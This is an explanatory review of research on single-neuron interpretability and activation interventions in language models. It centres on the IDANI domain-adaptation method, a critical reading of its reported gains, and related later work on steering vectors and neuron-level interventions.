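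Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, cite Antverg and Belinkov's work as their example of the activation-based approach, and object that raw activations may not reliably show a neuron's importance. In Meta's Llama 3, they raise each neuron's value from zero to its actual level in ten steps and add up the effect on the prediction. They then keep the neurons that contribute unusually often when the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. This score is based on the model's output, so it takes the second fault into account, unlike ranking by averages. They found neurons associated with these categories in every layer.

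### Are neurons the right unit?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to study single neurons, which may depend on what one means by "neuron". In Antverg and Belinkov's work, a neuron is a position in a layer's representation. Each transformer layer also contains a small network called an MLP, which expands the representation into a longer list of numbers (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and compresses the result back to the original size. Many researchers use "neuron" for the numbers in this longer list.

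Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared these options on subject–verb agreement, such as "the parents are" against "the parent is". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's choice of verb when all other units are fixed at their average values. Sets of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than sets of positions in the MLP's compressed output. With a better way of scoring neurons, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. This set was as small as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split representations into more interpretable parts.

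Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each number in the long list separately, which gives the individual positions there a special role. No such function is applied to the compressed output. A layer's representation is a running sum that includes these outputs, so there is some reason to doubt that its individual positions are natural units either. However, Arora and colleagues tested Llama, not M-BERT.

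The doubt remains even though translation works with 30 or 60 neurons. Suppose individual neurons meant nothing in particular, and the gaps between the masculine and feminine averages followed a bell curve across all 768. The 50 largest gaps would still account for about a third of the total squared gap. Multiplied by up to eight, they could be enough to change a word's gender.

For MLP neurons, the evidence that small groups matter is now much stronger. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence predictions together across ten million passages of text. They tested each group on new text both by zeroing it and by keeping it while zeroing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. Neither test uses averages for different labels,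 so the objection to translation doesn't apply.

One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Zeroing these neurons usually changed the prediction a great deal, while zeroing six random neurons did almost nothing. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers involved left the prediction nearly intact. The ten were those six and four that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all passages. Another group detects the plural "-s". After "Finally, some NGOs", the model's top prediction was "are", but removing nine of that group's neurons changed it to "leaders", as if the text had read "NGO".

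Zeroing a handful of neurons worked here, whereas zeroing hundreds failed in M-BERT. The model and the kind of neuron both differ, so the reason isn't certain, but redundancy probably contributes. Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one of the six "an" neurons did almost no damage, but removing several did a lot. An intervention has to change enough of the neurons that serve the same function, and Shilov and colleagues search for such groups directly.

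Small groups of neurons explain only part of what the model does. Using groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new passages, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The unexplained contributions may come from computations spread over many more neurons, or from groups that the search missed.

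## Can changing a few neurons adapt a model to unfamiliar text?

In airline reviews, words like "terrorist" and "kidnapped" are good evidence that a review is negative, but in a film review they may only describe the plot. A model trained to classify airline reviews as positive or negative can therefore misclassify film reviews. In IDANI, Antverg and colleagues tried to correct such errors by shifting the values of a few of the model's neurons, using the neuron rankings and translation formula that Antverg and Belinkov had used on grammar.

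Most domain adaptation happens during training. Developers train the model on labelled text from the old domain (the source) and unlabelled text from the new one (the target), so that its representations suit both. This doesn't help when a new kind of text appears after the model is finished. IDANI is designed to adapt the finished model without changing its weights, using only the source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples.

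### How the method works

With airline reviews as the source and film reviews as the target, IDANI has four steps:

1. Run both sets of reviews through the model and average each neuron's values over each set.
2. Rank the neurons by how well they distinguish the two domains. PROBELESS scores a neuron by the gap between its two averages, and LINEAR uses the weights of a probe that predicts the domain.
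3. In every film review's representation, shift the k top-ranked neurons in the direction of the airline average.
4. Give the altered representation to the model's existing classifier, without retraining it.

The third step is translation, with two domains in place of two labels:

h′ₙ = hₙ + αₙ (sₙ − tₙ)

Here sₙ and tₙ are neuron n's average activations over the source and target reviews. As before, the coefficient αₙ equals the scaling value for the top-ranked neuron and decreases for lower-ranked neurons.

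Suppose the top-ranked neuron averages 0.6 on airline reviews and 0.2 on film reviews. At the default scaling value of 8, a value of 0.2 on a film review becomes 3.4 (0.2 + 8 × 0.4).

Changing this neuron moves an average film review from 0.4 below the airline average to 2.8 above it, seven times as far away as before. Any coefficient above 2 increases the distance. Antverg and colleagues expect the classifier to do better because the altered representation is more like those of the airline reviews it learned from, but that can't be the whole reason when the default settings help.

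There is a simpler possibility. The shift is the same for every film review, and Antverg and colleagues apply it in BERT's last layer, just before the classifier. If the classifier is a single linear layer, a common choice with BERT, it computes a weighted sum for each label, and adding a fixed shift δ to the representation gives:

w·(h + δ) + b = w·h + (b + w·δ)

Each label's score then changes by a constant, whatever the review contains, so IDANI only moves the classifier's threshold, for example by making it more likely to label any film review positive. (The equivalence isn't exact for some BERT classifiers, which have an extra nonlinear layer.) The paper doesn't compare IDANI with a plain change of threshold, which would be the obvious check.

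The averages are also computed without using the labels. If most of the airline reviews were negative and most of the film reviews positive, the difference between the averages would reflect sentiment as well as subject, and the shift would push film reviews towards "negative".

### Results with the default settings

Antverg and colleagues tested 52 pairs of source and target domains. Twenty were for sentiment analysis, using reviews of airlines, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Twenty were for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The remaining twelve were for aspect identification, in which the model marks the words that name what a reviewer is judging, such as "price" or "service". Those reviews covered restaurants, laptops, other devices and web services.

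For each task and source domain, they fine-tuned BERT-base on a small training set of about 1,300 to 3,500 examples, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They measured accuracy for sentiment and F1 for the other two tasks. F1 is a score out of 100. In aspect identification, it is lower when the model misses aspect words or marks other words as aspects.

The default settings, a scaling value of 8 and 50 neurons, came from the grammar experiments. Antverg and colleagues also report the best result for each pair over a grid of settings, with scaling values from 1 to 10 and anywhere from 0 to 768 neurons:

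| | Improved | Damaged | Neither | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBELESS, default | 21 | 9 | 22 | +0.25 |
| LINEAR, default | 23 | 7 | 22 | +0.25 |
| PROBELESS, best settings | 51 | 0 | 1 | +1.77 |
| LINEAR, best settings | 50 | 0 | 2 | +0.93 |

A pair counts as improved if its average gain over the five seeds is larger than the standard error, a measure of how uncertain that average is. This threshold is low enough that, if IDANI had no effect, chance alone would on average produce about ten improved pairs and ten damaged ones out of 52. The actual count of 21 improved pairs is well above that, although the pairs aren't independent because several targets share one fine-tuned model.

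The average gain of 0.25 points depends almost entirely on two pairs, both with restaurant reviews as the source. On the other fifty pairs, PROBELESS lowered performance by about 0.2 points on average.

Some of the largest losses are in the "neither" column. From airline to book reviews, PROBELESS lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on average, with a standard error of 4.8. From airline to DVD reviews, the paper's own example, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, with a standard error of 5.4. That error means single runs typically differed by around 12 points, so a developer with one trained model could do much better or much worse than the average.

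LINEAR was the safer choice at the default settings, probably because PROBELESS moves the representation further at the same settings. LINEAR gained 2.1 points from airline to DVD reviews, and its worst loss on any pair was 0.7 points.

### The best settings are a ceiling

Antverg and colleagues report far better figures for the best settings, but they chose those settings by checking the labels of the test examples, which a user with unlabelled text doesn't have. The grid also includes changing no neurons, so the best setting can never do worse than the original model, and the damaged column has to be zero. Picking the best of many noisy results also produces small gains by luck. From book to electronics reviews, for example, the best gain was 0.1 points, or about two reviews out of 2,000. The average gain of 1.77 points is therefore the most that IDANI could have achieved on these data,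 and a user should expect less.

Four pairs, all with PROBELESS, show how much the results vary:

| Source → target | Unaltered model | Default settings | Best settings | Model trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants → Service | 33.2 | 44.4 | 52.0 | 81.2 |
| Restaurants → Laptops | 44.1 | 53.6 | 58.5 | 85.5 |
| Service → Restaurants | 55.6 | 51.4 | 55.9 | 83.4 |
| Airline → DVD | 75.5 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 89.2 |

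The first two rows show the largest gains in the paper, 18.8 and 14.4 F1 points at the best settings. (The paper's main text swaps these two gains, but its appendix lists them by pair.) These gains are substantial, but they close less than 40% of the gap to a model trained on the target domain, and the default settings close less than a quarter. In the opposite direction, from web services to restaurants, the default settings lowered F1 by 4.2 points and the best settings raised it by only 0.3.

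Many of the other pairs left little room for improvement. A model trained on DVD reviews scored 89.4% on book reviews, better than the 88.0% of a model trained on book reviews. For natural language inference, the average gap between the unaltered model and one trained on the target was 3.3 points. The largest gain there was 2.0 points, for a model trained on articles in the magazine *Slate* and tested on telephone conversations.

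PROBELESS had the higher ceiling in 47 of the 52 pairs, which Antverg and colleagues consider consistent with the grammar results. Here each ranking had its own best scaling value and number of neurons, so LINEAR could partly make up for choosing neurons with smaller gaps. But the grid stopped at a scaling value of 10, and stronger interventions were still giving better results when the model was adapted from restaurants to web services. The limit may therefore have kept interventions using LINEAR from moving the representation far enough.

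To see what IDANI had changed, Antverg and colleagues listed the words associated with the largest improvements. The list for adapting from airline to DVD reviews included "terrorist", "kidnapped" and "insanely", and the one for restaurants to laptops included "SSD", "Acer" and "speed". The researchers conclude that IDANI acts on information about the domain. The lists fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if IDANI only moved the threshold. A general push towards "positive" would correct reviews that the model had wrongly called negative, which are the ones likely to contain "terrorist". A list of the words with the largest losses would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

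### Choosing the settings without labels

Antverg and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that its settings are hard to choose. When adapting a model from airline to DVD reviews, changing fewer than 50 neurons would have worked better, and with 50 neurons the best scaling value was 5. When adapting from restaurants to web services, the gains continued up to about 100 neurons. No single setting suits both cases, and they know of no way to find the right one for a new pair of domains.

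They suggest labelling a few target examples, trying every setting in the grid on them and using the best for the rest. They didn't test this, so it's unclear how many examples are needed. Needing labelled examples also weakens the case for IDANI, because someone who has them could instead fine-tune the model on them or adjust its threshold. They didn't compare IDANI with other adaptation methods, on the grounds that those need target data during training or several source domains.

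### Later work on shifting activations

Changing a model's activations while it runs has since become a large field, usually called steering. In the most common version, which is close to translation, researchers average a layer's activations over examples with and without some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and add a multiple of the difference. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering is a form of model adaptation in its own right, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. They rate steering by differences as needing little compute, reliable and easy to undo, with mixed evidence on whether it generalises. IDANI had treated changing activations as adaptation four years earlier. Their paper doesn't cite IDANI, and neither do the next two, so the similarities aren't evidence of influence.

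Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, also used a difference of averages to correct trained classifiers, including BERT, but to reduce bias rather than adapt to a new domain. In one set of bird photographs, waterbirds nearly always appear in front of water, and an ordinary classifier was right only 62% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. Removing the difference between the average representations of the common and rare combinations raised that accuracy to about 76% when they used the difference from one layer. Retraining the model gave 91%.

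Their formula removes the part of a representation that lies along the difference, so the size of the change depends on the example and there is no scaling value to choose. They still needed labelled data to pick the layer. In a test that classified faces by gender, applying the formula at the best single layer raised the worst group's accuracy from 74% to 80%, but using a separate difference at every layer lowered it to 51% or less. They suggest domain shift, the problem IDANI addresses, as a subject for future work.

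*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaRAS, a method that works more like IDANI. Dong and colleagues used it to reduce the mistakes that Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, makes in mathematics and programming. They averaged each MLP neuron's activation separately over correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. They kept the neurons whose average changed sign between the two, ranked them by the size of the difference, and shifted the activations of only the top ones. They rejected probe weights as unreliable. A separate predictor switches the intervention on only when the model seems likely to fail.

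On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 48% to 61%, while changing neurons chosen by probe weights lowered it to 43% and changing random neurons lowered it to 35%. The percentages imply a test of 23 problems, so the gain is three more correct answers. On two larger mathematics benchmarks, the gains were 1.6 and 0.8 points. The best results came from changing about 50 neurons, as IDANI does by default, but by 0.3 or 0.4 times the difference instead of 8 times. Stronger interventions did worse.

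Both Dong and colleagues and Antverg found that averages are a better guide to interventions than probes are. In the grammar experiments, PROBELESS may have owed some of its lead to pushing the neurons further. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, largely avoided this problem. They compared a whole range of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. When λ is small, w is close to a direction that separates the classes well, as a good probe does. When λ is very large, w is the difference between the averages. Sadeghi and Becker set the strength for each direction so that all the directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

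In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference of averages as those that classified best. This supports PROBELESS only indirectly, because Sadeghi and Becker changed whole representations, while PROBELESS and LINEAR both shift along the difference of averages and differ only in which neurons they include. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than the plain difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

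Even when steering works on average, it can fail on many individual examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 towards 36 different behaviours and found that about a third of the answers moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. These failures are hard to reconcile with Ostermann and colleagues' rating of such methods as reliable. Steering worked best when the differences for individual examples pointed the same way and the two groups overlapped little along the line between their averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that when the differences point the same way, fewer examples are needed for a stable average.

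The overlap measure might help with IDANI's settings problem, because it requires only a label for which domain each text comes from. It could show in advance whether two domains differ in a consistent way, but not whether that difference causes the model's errors.

Other researchers have replaced fixed settings with learned or adaptive ones. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) reports that no fixed intervention suits every question, and proposes calculating each neuron's adjustment from the activations the question produces. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) starts from differences in activations, then optimises which few neurons to change and by how much, accounting for their interactions.

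*SPeaR* (2026) addresses almost the same problem as IDANI. It adapts a finished model with frozen weights using unlabelled target data, but has no access to the source data. It trains a small set of extra parameters that adjust the representations. *CoDA* (2026) does something similar for reasoning in language models, training an adapter on worked examples from the source domain and unlabelled questions from the target. Both methods require training, whereas IDANI's main attraction is that it needs only two averages.
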